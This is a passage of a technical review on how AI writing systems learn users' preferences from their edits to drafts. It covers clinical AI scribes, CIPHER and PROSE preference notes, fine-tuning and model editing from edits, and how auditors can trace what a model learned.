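Some of the best logs of real edits come from AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation for the clinician to correct and sign. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 groups of edits by 73 clinicians. Of these groups, 40.0% involved tests or other orders, 30.3% involved symptoms and 27.3% involved medication. Only 7.2% changed the politeness or certainty of the language. That figure understates how often clinicians edited for style, because the coding scheme had no category for shortening or reorganising text, which they also did frequently. Even so, many of the edits concerned facts about the patient.

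Some factual corrections contain a general lesson. If the consultation mentioned a drug and the draft left it out, the system can learn to include such details. But the clinician may instead have added something the system had no access to, such as a later test result. Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of notes in a set of 30,000 real consultations had at least one such addition. An LLM flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 of those by hand and confirmed 80% of them. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be nearer a third, or it could be higher than the estimate if the LLM missed many notes.

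Even if these additions are correct, a model trained to reproduce them learns to state things for which it has no evidence. Jeong and colleagues trained small models on simulated edits of this kind and had nurse practitioners compare summaries of ten hospital stays. For eight of the stays, the original model's summary was better supported by the patient's notes than the trained model's.

*DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps people coordinate by email, tries to avoid this problem by instructing its LLM to learn only from changes to an email's format and style, and to ignore changes to content such as dates. This filter is sensible, but it would also discard a content edit that reflects a general rule, such as always giving suppliers a deadline. Some edits are also inherently hard to predict, as Kikuta (2026) found in *Edit Recommendation* when testing whether LLMs could anticipate the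 changes users asked for in real chat logs.

### Edits that stop halfway or go wrong

An edited text may be better than the draft without being what the user wanted. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited LLM drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies, and also wrote other pieces without help. By an automatic measure of style, editing moved the drafts towards each person's own writing, but the edited texts remained closer to LLM text. The participants still felt that the edited texts represented their style.

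These people may have finished editing and found the draft's style acceptable. Either way, the edited text reflects the draft as well as the person's taste, so a system that treats it as a perfect example of that taste will learn some of the LLM's habits as if they were the user's.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, allow for partial improvement. One of their methods treats the edited text only as better than the draft. Their mathematical analysis assumes that

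q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that the user changes y into y′, and π* is the probability that an ideal system would write a given text. If the ideal system would write the short email to Marta four times as often as the long one, the user must be four times as likely to shorten the long one as to lengthen the short one. So a user can stop early or even make a draft worse, as long as their edits lean towards better texts in the same ratio as the ideal system's probabilities.

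Hasty edits can also leave a text inconsistent. *Deep Interaction* (2026), which lets people correct an LLM's written reasoning, notes that users mainly fix the faulty passage in the middle and may leave the rest unchanged to save effort. The system therefore discards most of what follows the correction. Someone editing an email might change the delivery date in the opening line and miss the same date further down. Software that used the edited email as an example would learn from a text with two conflicting dates.

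Careful edits may not improve a text by other people's standards. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors reviewed notes that an AI system had written after simulated consultations, and often shortened them. An independent panel compared the edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care. The edits may have suited the doctors who made them, but under PRELUDE they would count as evidence of faults in the drafts.

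### Text that nobody edited

PRELUDE gives an unedited draft the best possible score. When the user makes few or no edits, Gao and colleagues' learning method, CIPHER, stores the preference it used for the draft as if the user had confirmed it. That is reasonable only if the user read the draft.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports on 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted a reply to every patient message. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and 80% of the messages received no response. The professionals neither edited nor approved the drafts for those messages. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports on a Dutch-language trial in which clinicians started from the draft for 529 of 919 replies, but only 227 replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. A log has to show whether the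 user ignored a draft, replaced it or sent it unchanged.

Even a signature is weak evidence that a draft was right. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes drafted by three commercial scribes. Between 28% and 97% contained a verified failure, depending on how strict the standard was. Clinicians are supposed to catch these failures before signing, but omissions are especially hard to spot because, as *For the record* points out, the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Software could at least record whether the user opened the draft and for how long. It should then treat an unopened draft as no evidence.

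### Several people with different standards

When a system pools edits from several people, it may have no single preference to infer. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that doctors preferred concise, neutral drafts while support staff liked warmer ones. If both groups edit the same system's drafts, one will delete greetings that the other puts back, and drafts that average the two preferences might suit neither group.

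People disagree about which edits are general improvements and which reflect personal taste, so separating the two is not an easy solution. Jeong and colleagues asked nurse practitioners to sort 25 edits into these categories, with three judging each edit, and all three agreed on only 16. The LLM that sorted edits automatically matched the majority on 13, hardly better than chance.

Some people also edit far more than others. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identifies a group of 28 heavy editors whose changes removed an average of 133 everyday terms. A system that weighted every changed word equally would learn mostly from such editors.

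People can agree when they settle on a standard beforehand. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, found that professional writers agreed on what was wrong with LLM prose, and grouped the faults into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. Writers then edited 1,057 paragraphs using those categories. Each edit so came with a kind of reason, but the researchers had to hire people to provide it.

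### Asking for the reason

*Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023) describes a small study in which people edited AI summaries of their own meetings and explained what their changes meant. Additions and rewording consistently made a summary more relevant to the person. Deletions were ambiguous. Two people said they might delete a task because it was done, three because it was redundant and two because it was wrong. Only the last reason clearly means the system made a factual mistake. One participant worried about a system learning from deletions, since the deleted item might matter to somebody else.

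A short answer from the user can resolve this kind of ambiguity, but asking about every edit takes time. The clinicians in Guo and colleagues' study made about 3.6 groups of edits per note, so a ten-second question about each group would take about 36 seconds. According to TechTarget, AI drafts save about 20 seconds per patient message, which two such questions would use up. Microsoft warns in its design guidance for AI products that repeated corrections can be more work for users than doing the task themselves.

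Software therefore has to choose its questions well. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives an LLM a list of possible preferences with their probabilities, and has it ask the one question that would best reveal which preference the user holds. For Marta's email, the software could ask whether the user would also drop the greeting in a first email to a new supplier. If the answer is yes, the rules about every email and about suppliers remain possible, and if it is no, the other three do. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), a system for learning which qualities people value in student essays, asks follow-up questions about anything still vague because a first answer may be incomplete.

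The software could also wait to ask until the possible rules give different results for a new email. It could then show Marta's email beside the new one and ask whether to leave out the greeting again. Like ripple-down rules, this would use people's ability to compare two concrete cases, and the user wouldn't have to answer anything if no such email came up.

*Promptile* (2026), which suggests reusable pieces of prompts, learns from repeated edits instead of asking the user questions. If a user keeps rewriting a suggestion in the same way, the system offers the revised version in similar situations. But unless the circumstances vary, repeated edits don't show where a change should apply. Ten curt replies to Marta, a supplier, would make it very unlikely that the user wanted a curt tone just once, but they wouldn't show whether the user wanted it in messages to suppliers or in replies generally.

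Asking users why they made an edit also reveals facts that the software could not have known. If the user explains that they changed the delivery date because Marta had just phoned, the software can keep the new date for this order without learning a general rule from it. A later inspector can also read the reason for the change, which the edit alone does not show.

The reason a user gives for an edit may be a poor guide to other emails. If a busy user answers "too long", that reason applies to every email, even if they were thinking only of replies. Compton and Jansen found the same weakness in experts' justifications. Software would need to check the answer against earlier emails that the user had read and approved.

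Software that doesn't ask users why they made an edit can at least avoid inventing a reason. *DoubleAgents* tells its LLM to describe what the user changed and under what circumstances, and instructs it "Do not infer motives". One example records that the user replaced "Best regards," with "Thanks," in a first email to Jack about available dates. The entry doesn't specify when the change should apply again, but it also contains no guess that a later reader could mistake for the user's reason.

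## Preferences inferred from edits and stored as text

*DoubleAgents* records what a user changed but not why. CIPHER, the learning method that Gao and colleagues published with PRELUDE in 2024, responds to a large edit by asking an LLM what preference would explain it, then stores the answer as a short note. The model's weights stay the same, and the user can read, rewrite or delete any note.

### How CIPHER works

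Each round goes as follows:

1. The software converts the new context, such as an article to summarise, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings.
2. It compares this embedding with those of all earlier contexts and retrieves the notes from the k most similar ones.
3. If k is more than 1, an LLM merges the retrieved notes into one short phrase.
4. An LLM writes the draft with that phrase in its prompt.
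5. The user edits the draft.
6. If the edit distance exceeds a set threshold, an LLM compares the two versions and names the preference that best explains the edits. Otherwise the software reuses the phrase from step 4. Either way, it stores the phrase with the context's embedding as a new note.

The measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

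Gao and colleagues tried k = 1 and k = 5, each with two embedding models, BERT and MPNET.

The step 6 prompt also shapes the notes. It requests a short phrase and includes the instruction to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used", which steers the LLM away from the unusual tastes a user most needs the system to learn. The step 3 prompt presents the retrieved notes as preferences that have already worked, although a note inferred after a large edit may never have been tried.

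### Results with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues ran CIPHER for 200 rounds on each of two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes. GPT-4, a leading model then but since overtaken, wrote the drafts, inferred the preferences and played the user. The simulated user had a fixed preference for each of five types of document and four types of email. For film reviews, it wanted summaries written as direct, concise questions and answers. CIPHER was not told the type. The simulated user first judged whether a draft suited the preference and edited it only if it did not, because GPT-4 rewrote even satisfactory drafts when simply told to edit.

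The table gives averages over three runs, with the standard deviation of the edit distance in brackets. A description counts as correct if its wording is closer to the true preference for that type than to the preference for any other type.

| Version | Summaries: total edit distance | Summaries: correct descriptions | Emails: total edit distance | Emails: correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
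| No learning | 48,269 (957) | – | 31,103 (900) | – |
| CIPHER, k = 1, MPNET | 33,926 (4,000) | 52% | 10,781 (1,711) | 44% |
| CIPHER, k = 5, MPNET | 32,974 (195) | 48% | 10,058 (1,709) | 47% |
| CIPHER, k = 1, BERT | 37,637 (3,025) | 57% | 12,634 (4,868) | 49% |
| CIPHER, k = 5, BERT | 35,811 (3,384) | 48% | 8,391 (3,038) | 36% |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 (1,451) | 100% | 1,851 (243) | 100% |

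The best version on each task cut edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Supplying the true preference would have cut it by 86% and 94%. Storing a separate note for each context clearly helped. A simpler method, which inferred one preference from the first five edits and applied it to everything, led to 35% more editing of summaries than no learning.

The descriptions were correct in only 36% to 57% of rounds, where guessing would give 20% for summaries and 25% for emails. On both tasks, the version with the most accurate descriptions had the highest edit distance of the four. On emails, the version with the lowest edit distance also had the least accurate descriptions.

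The ranking of the four versions could easily change, because there were only three runs and the standard deviation for the best email version is more than a third of its average. The results therefore don't establish that worse descriptions produce better emails. The safer conclusion is that a large drop in editing doesn't show that the notes are right.

If the drafts suit the user while the notes describe some other taste, the notes are not faithful, because they leave out whatever makes the drafts suitable. But part of the mismatch may come from the scoring. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) point out in *PREDICT* that "short", "brief" or "concise" appears in four of the five summary preferences. A note about the wrong type of document can therefore still improve a summary, even though it earns no credit in the accuracy score.

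Gao and colleagues also ran small tests with people, using only summaries. Seven evaluators from the researchers' personal network compared 15 pairs. The majority preferred CIPHER's summary in 73.3% of pairs when the alternative came from a system that had past edits in its prompt. When the alternative was written with the true preference, the reported figure was 23.7%, which no whole number of 15 pairs gives. In another test, three people edited 20 summaries, and their total edit distance averaged 211 for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for those written with the true preference. Because the researchers told everyone which preference to assume, the tests show that people noticed much the same differences as GPT-4, but not whether CIPHER can learn what a real person wants.

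### Similarity search as a hidden condition

Unlike a ripple-down rule, a CIPHER note has no written condition for when it applies. The software retrieves a note for a new document only if the note's own document is among the k stored documents most similar to the new one. This test is in effect the note's condition, but nobody can read it, because it depends on the embedding model and on every other document in the store.

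Suppose CIPHER stored "brief, no greeting" after the user edited an email to Marta about cardboard boxes. A customer then writes to complain that their boxes arrived crushed. Because the subject is similar, CIPHER may retrieve the note and draft a curt reply. The user would also have dropped the greeting from a quick question to a colleague about holiday dates, but CIPHER may not retrieve the note for that email. In effect, the note applies "in emails about boxes", and nobody would have chosen that condition.

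In Gao and colleagues' summary task, 66% to 82% of the retrieved notes came from the right type of document. Some errors involved Wikipedia articles whose subjects were close to another type, such as articles on films that brought back notes about film reviews. For emails, about 26% of the retrieved notes came from the right type, compared with 25% expected by chance.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the other email results. With k = 1, the software uses the retrieved note unchanged. If retrieval were unrelated to the type of email, about 25% of the descriptions should have been correct, rather than 44% to 49%. Perhaps notes from the wrong type of email still systematically resembled the right preference, or one of the figures is wrong.

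Even after finding notes on the right subject, a model must decide whether the preference applies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. In the second situation, the user's wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 still followed the preference, advising the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

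A filter that checked whether the preference was relevant to the request passed both situations in 98.6% of pairs. It identified the subject correctly, but that didn't help decide whether the preference applied. Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, answered both situations properly in 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's share from 17.9% to 26.8%. These figures may somewhat understate the models' performance, because the researchers excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, which can be a sensible reply. Even so, the models used the preference in both situations in at least 71% of the pairs that remained.

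Similarity also does not account for time. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) calls it "a proxy for the wrong quantity", because two texts on the same subject can date from before and after the user changed their mind. CIPHER keeps every note and does not consider its age, so it can retrieve a preference the user has since dropped.

One remedy is to write the condition down. *TellOnce* (2026), a system for coding agents, stores explicit corrections as rules with a stated scope, and later feedback can revise those rules.

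### Checking notes against earlier writing

PREDICT and its successor PROSE, which Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) presented in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, are designed to make the notes more precise. PROSE has an LLM write a text from the current description, compare it with the user's own text and revise the description, up to five times. It then splits the description into components, such as "use emojis", and checks each one against relevant texts the user wrote earlier. An LLM scores each comparison from −2 (the text contradicts the component) to +2 (the text confirms it), and PROSE deletes components whose average score falls below a threshold.

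This is the closest any of these systems comes to checking a cornerstone case, but it is much weaker. Suppose three earlier emails score 2, 2 and −2 for a component. The average is 0.67, above the 0.5 threshold used with GPT-4o, so the component stays even though one email contradicts it. PROSE also never redrafts the earlier emails to see whether they would change.

The researchers measured how well each text matched the true preferences, on a scale where 0% means writing without any preferences and 100% means writing with the true ones. PROSE scored 33 points more than CIPHER, but a version that worked like CIPHER and used PROSE's prompts came within 12 points of PROSE. About 21 of the 33 points therefore came from better-worded prompts. Changing the wording of the inference prompt could produce different notes from the same edits, so an auditable record should include the prompt version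 in use.

The check against earlier texts added less than two points. In PREDICT's tests it added between 1.6 and 7.0. The check removed bad components, such as "include personal details about characters", which fitted only one passage. But the LLM had mostly ignored these components, so removing them hardly changed the texts. An auditor should still want them removed, because someone reading the stored preferences would expect them to affect the texts.

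The order of the components mattered more than the check did. Sorting them by length reduced performance by 11%. So someone could read every component and still not know what text they would produce.

PROSE learns from texts that users write independently, partly because a draft influences what its editor writes, as Baumler and colleagues also found. Without a draft, edit distance, the measure behind CIPHER's main results, largely stopped indicating how accurate the preference description was. In PRELUDE, where the simulated user edits a draft, the correlation between edit distance and accuracy was −0.43 (−1 would mean that better descriptions always went with less editing). The correlation was 0.01 when the simulated user wrote separately.

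On average, putting the user's earlier texts straight into the prompt matched the user's preferences better than using PROSE's notes, scoring 1.37 against 1.07 on a scale from −2 to 2. Combining the two scored 1.49. Some information about a person's preferences is evidently lost when an LLM turns their writing into notes. In a test with 16 people, the combined version won 69.4% of comparisons with the earlier texts alone and 91.8% with CIPHER. But its outputs depend partly on texts whose lessons nobody has written down, so the notes are a less complete account of what the system does.

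### Deciding which lessons to keep

An LLM that explains an edit can easily mistake a single event for a lasting trait. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people judge 1,983 statements that an LLM had inferred about users from conversations. The judges found problems with an additional 22% of the statements when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. Among the statements they were unsure about, the most common problem was overgeneralisation, at 54%. In one case, the LLM inferred from a single translation request that a user was learning French.

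This fault looks fairly easy to reduce. The researchers trained a small model on the human judgements to flag unsupported statements, then sent the flagged ones back to the LLM to revise. In a trial with 250 statements, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Keep*, train a language model to make the decision itself. Their system, SkillGrain, takes written comments rather than edits. It splits each comment into single rules, marks each rule as reusable or specific to the request, and adds only the reusable ones to a text list. If a user writes "shorter, and the delivery is on 19 May", the first part should go on the list and the second should not. One part of the training reward is

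r = 2⁻ⁿ

where n is the number of one-off details that end up in the list, so each such detail halves it.

The researchers tested SkillGrain on five writing tasks, using 1,498 training examples, 998 test examples, simulated feedback and three small models. It scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than the best alternative on a 100-point scale. When asked to follow the same procedure without training, two of the three models did worse than with no stored rules, and the third improved by only 0.2 points.

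The training also changed how the models write. One model scored 70.4 with no training or stored rules. Training it only to write better responses raised the score to 80.0, and the full method raised it to 82.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes to the weights, which an inspector who read only the list of rules would miss.

A system that filters feedback also needs to record what it discards. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) sorts feedback into required fixes, optional refinements and comments from which nothing reliable can be learned. If a system wrongly puts a correction in the last group and logs only what it keeps, the user will see the same mistake again and nobody will be able to find out why.

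### Human and simulated users

Most of the evidence so far comes from LLMs simulating users, much as programs simulated the experts in tests of ripple-down rules. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two similar methods on both people and simulated users. One method kept a running list of written preferences, and the other put the last five edits in the prompt.

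In the simulation, GPT-4o edited summaries of 20 Wikipedia articles for a particular audience, such as young children watching television. After a single edit, both methods did better than no learning, but then they stopped improving.

For the human version, the researchers recruited 76 people to review ten summaries each. They kept 30 after dropping those who didn't finish, took under five minutes or left the first summary unchanged. People whose system learned from past edits changed the last summary about as much as the first. Those in the running-list group changed less by the end, but the researchers distrusted this result because all eight people in that group seemed to have only cut sentences, and slow loading may have driven away the more careful participants. The researchers concluded that neither method had helped.

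With only 8 to 13 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit, and neither method used CIPHER's similarity search. The differences between GPT-4o's edits and people's are more informative. GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent, which made its preferences easier to infer. Its texts for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. One note inferred from a person's edits read "the user shortened the summary significantly". The note described the edit correctly but was useless as an instruction because it gave no target length, and later summaries came out no shorter.

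Larger studies also found that simulated users behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too alike, which made the systems look more successful than they were with people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people compare four models and had GPT-4o imitate each person. The imitations ranked the models in roughly the same order as the people did but predicted individual judgements poorly. Simulation may therefore be good enough to show that CIPHER beats a rival method, but it is much weaker evidence that a note describes what a particular user wants.

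People do not reliably prefer answers that use stored information about them. In 38.7% of comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred the answer that used stored information, and in 41.9% they preferred the one that did not. Stored information helped GPT and Claude but not Gemini. Zhang and colleagues found that people rated personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges gave the personalised answers inflated scores. This is a reason for caution about PROSE's main results, which also rely on an LLM judge.

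### Tracing and undoing a note

After 200 rounds, CIPHER has 200 short phrases, which a person could read in a few minutes. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the store contains each phrase and an embedding, but not the document, the draft or the edit, so a reader who doubts a phrase needs a separate log to find the correction behind it. PROSE keeps the user's text alongside the components, and *Promptile* keeps the task and the supporting evidence with each piece of prompt it stores.

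Merging makes it harder to tell which notes produced an output. In round 199 of one run, the phrase for a film review was "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity", though the simulated user had never wanted whimsy in film reviews. The word also appears in phrases for summaries of research papers, so it may have spread from there. Confirming this would require knowing which five notes the LLM had merged. Logging the notes' numbers and the merged phrase would add little overhead.

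Deleting a note doesn't necessarily remove its effect. Suppose the software retrieves "no greeting" for a later email and merges it with four other notes into "brief, friendly, no greeting". The user sends the resulting draft unchanged, and the software stores the merged phrase as a new note. If the user then deletes the original, the new note still contains the instruction, and the software can merge it into later notes. Removing the instruction completely would require a record of which notes each phrase came from.

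Adding a note can also stop an old one from being used. With k = 5, a new note about boxes may take the fifth place from an older note that had been working well. The older note remains in the store unchanged but no longer affects those emails. CIPHER does not check for this. A new ripple-down rule can change conclusions only for cases that the faulty rule decided, whereas a new CIPHER note can affect any later document that is similar enough.

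To predict the next draft, a reader would have to guess which notes the software will retrieve, how the LLM will merge them and how it will apply the result. *Promptile* removes much of the guesswork by putting the retrieved pieces in the input box, where the user can remove or rearrange them before the LLM receives them. The user could then delete "no greeting" before the LLM drafts the reply to the angry customer, provided they read the box every time.

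## Edits used to train model weights

CIPHER stores its notes as sentences that the user can delete. A developer can instead train the model on the edits themselves, so that it drafts short replies, for example, without any stored instruction. Misra and colleagues describe three ways to do this, each based on a different interpretation of what an edit means.

### Imitation, preference and cost

The user who edited the email to Marta cut it from 37 words to 12. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, treats the 12-word version as the right answer and trains the model to imitate it. Training looks for the model π that maximises

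(1/n) Σ log π(yᵢ′ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of edits in the log, xᵢ is the request behind edit i, and yᵢ′ is the edited text. The term π(yᵢ′ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model writes that text for that request, and Σ sums over all n edits. The original draft doesn't appear in the formula, so the model learns nothing directly from what the user removed.

Preference training uses the draft yᵢ too, and assumes only that the edited text is better. Misra and colleagues use a common version called direct preference optimization, which maximises

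(1/n) Σ log σ(β log [π(yᵢ′ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ′ | xᵢ)] − β log [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)])

The model before training is π₀, so each fraction shows how much more or less likely training has made a text. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the fractions affect that value.

With β = 0.5, doubling the probability of the short email and halving that of the long one raises σ from 0.5 to 0.67. Halving the probability of the short email and cutting that of the long one to an eighth would also raise σ to 0.67. Because σ depends only on how much the short email's probability changes relative to the long one's, training can make both texts less likely, and the formula doesn't determine what the model should write instead.

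The remaining method trains the LLM to minimise edit distance. A second model learns to predict how much editing a draft will need, and the LLM then learns by trial and error to write drafts that are predicted to need little. Because these predictions can be too low for unfamiliar drafts, Misra and colleagues' version uses the highest prediction that is still consistent with the log. They analysed this method mathematically but left it out of their experiment because it was hard to implement.

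### Strong and weak users

The theory depends on how far users improve a draft. Let γ be the lowest probability, over all possible drafts, that the user turns the draft into the best possible text. Misra and colleagues prove that

gap after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × gap before editing

where the gap is the distance between the probabilities of the texts produced and those of an ideal system. A model that imitates the edits perfectly inherits whatever gap they leave. If γ is 0.2, the edits may close only a fifth of the gap, and collecting more edits to the same model's drafts won't help. Repeated rounds can help, in which users edit the newly trained model's drafts and the developer trains it again. With enough edits in each round, ten rounds would leave about a tenth of the original gap.

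The error bound for preference training doesn't contain γ. This method requires that users' edits tend to improve the texts and that the log is varied enough to distinguish good models from bad ones. The cost method requires a cost that is easy to predict and a starting model that writes good texts fairly often.

To test this, Misra and colleagues simulated two kinds of user with the same hidden list of preferences. A strong user edits each draft to satisfy the whole list, while a weak user applies only some of the preferences each time and might shorten an email without changing its tone. The theory predicts that imitation will work well with a strong user's edits and poorly with a weak user's, while preference training should be less sensitive to the difference.

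### Results with simulated users

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. Another LLM, Qwen 3 32B, made the edits, once as a strong user and once as a weak one. Each trained model then wrote 200 new texts for the strong user, in three runs. The table gives the mean edit cost, the edit distance divided by the length of the draft.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
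|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| Imitation | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| Preference | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Imitation and preference in one formula | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

Imitation training worked as predicted. It reduced the editing that summaries needed by 43% when trained on the strong user's edits, but by less than 2% when trained on the weak user's. Preference training worked best for emails, whichever user had made the edits.

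For summaries, though, preference training on the strong user's edits led to 14% more editing than no training. The theory doesn't explain this, and training on the weak user's less thorough edits produced a better model. The model trained on the strong user's edits also did worse than the untrained one when Llama 3.3 70B did the editing, so the result wasn't specific to one simulated user.

This may be partly because the preference-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the output limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before measuring the cost. Repetition can't fully explain the result, because an average cost above 1 is possible only if the user made some drafts longer.

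Combining the two formulas worked far better on summaries, perhaps because the imitation part keeps the model likely to produce the edited text. It barely helped with emails from the weak user. Switching between models means trying each trained model on the new tasks and increasingly using those whose drafts need the least editing. This was never the best method, but its largest gap from the best was smaller than any other method's. A developer who switches between models should log which one wrote each draft.

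Even the combined method made mistakes about where a preference applied. It wrote a question-and-answer summary of an article on drug development when the user wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and it wrote ordinary prose when the user wanted questions and answers.

### Editing one preference at a time

Model editing changes selected weights to alter a single fact or preference. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) expresses each preference as a subject, a relation and a new answer, such as "my hobby", "is" and "cycling". The editing method ROME finds a layer of the network that seems to hold the old association, then calculates a small change to that layer's weights that makes the new answer likely.

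This looks promising for provenance because each change to the weights starts from one stated correction. But someone must first turn the user's edit into that statement, which again requires inferring a latent preference.

Huang, Cui and colleagues found that edited models kept following a preference through ten turns of unrelated conversation. Models that had read the preference only once, at the start, acknowledged it less than 20% of the time by the eighth turn. Repeating the preference in every prompt would probably prevent much of that decline. Scores on four general tests hardly changed after editing, but those results cover only five edits, and a user may make that many in a day.

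Longer sequences of edits have severely degraded many models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, applied a whole dataset of factual edits one after another to an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. With ROME, the model gave the new answer for 1% of the edited facts. With AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to limit interference between edits, it did so for 46%, but its score on unrelated questions fell from 15.5% to 8%. A system that stored the facts as text and retrieved them when needed got 90% right and left the unrelated score unchanged.

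A recent group of editors holds up much better than the ones Ren and colleagues tested, so their conclusion that editing weights consistently damages a model's abilities is too broad. These newer methods keep running averages of the signals from all earlier edits and use them to scale the next edit. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with their own version, and the model gave the new answer for 90.6% of the facts in one dataset. An older editor, MEMIT, scored 0.1%. The paper's longest tests ran to two million edits.

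Success rates also depend on the test. The usual test feeds the model the correct answer piece by piece and checks whether it predicts each next piece. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) found that AlphaEdit scored 0.91 this way but 0.60 when the model had to write the answer unaided. Their own method scored 0.94 and 0.83 on the same two tests.

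Those studies concern facts, while many user edits express taste or judgement. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that editing could shift a model slightly towards an expert's way of evaluating things, but often worked poorly when the model's way was initially very different from the expert's.

Huang, Chen and Yen (2026), in *PersonaEdit*, found clearer gains with opinions. For each of 30 survey respondents, they edited 200 of the person's answers into a model, and its accuracy in predicting the person's other answers rose from 33.4% to 44.7%. Putting basic personal details and three relevant past answers in a prompt, which anyone could read, achieved 44.6% without changing any weights.

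The side effects were erratic. In a further test with ten respondents, the researchers edited 120 answers on one topic into the model. Changes in accuracy on other questions about that topic ranged from a loss of 11.8 percentage points to a gain of 22.6, with losses for four people. Accuracy on other topics rose for nine of the ten. Similarity in meaning poorly predicted which answers would change, so an inspector wouldn't know where to look for damage.

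The editor GRACE avoids much of this by storing each edit as a separate entry outside the original weights. In Ren and colleagues' tests, GRACE left the model's score on unrelated questions intact, but the model answered only 3% of reworded questions correctly. Deleting an entry should undo its edit, although the entries are lists of numbers that people can't interpret.

### What an auditor can still find out

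The log of edits is still available after training, so an auditor can establish which edits the model was trained on. But there is no readable record of what the model learned from them, so the auditor has to investigate that indirectly.

Behavioural tests are the most practical method today. For the edit to Marta's email, the auditor could have the old and new models each write several times to a new supplier, an angry customer and a colleague, to see which of the five possible rules the new model's behaviour resembles. Such tests reveal only differences that somebody thought to look for, and general tests are a poor substitute. *PersonaEdit* tried three editing methods on two models and found that the average score on general tests moved by less than two points, even though edits could considerably change answers to neighbouring questions. Behavioural tests also don't identify which edit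 caused a change.

Data attribution tries to do that. The most common approach, influence functions, scores each training example z against an output q:

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is lower when the model makes a text more probable, and ∇L lists how L would change with each weight. H⁻¹ corrects for interactions between the effects of different weights. The score is high if training on z would also have made q more probable. Researchers approximate the score because it is impossible to calculate exactly for a large model.

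Data attribution methods work poorly when many examples teach the same lesson, such as a thousand edits that each delete a greeting. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts so they knew which documents taught each one. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found under 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

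One cause is that the standard loss gives little signal for words the model has already learned well. The signal for a word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it, so a word at 99% gets a fiftieth of the signal of a word at 50%. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. As a result, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

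That is a large improvement, but the tested facts had one-word answers, and a deleted greeting leaves no word in the edited text to trace. Ordinary keyword search also did well in the tests because the invented names were distinctive. An auditor could also search the log for drafts that lost a greeting, but the results wouldn't show which of them had influenced the model.

High influence scores aren't conclusive either. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. The sentences with high scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting examples.

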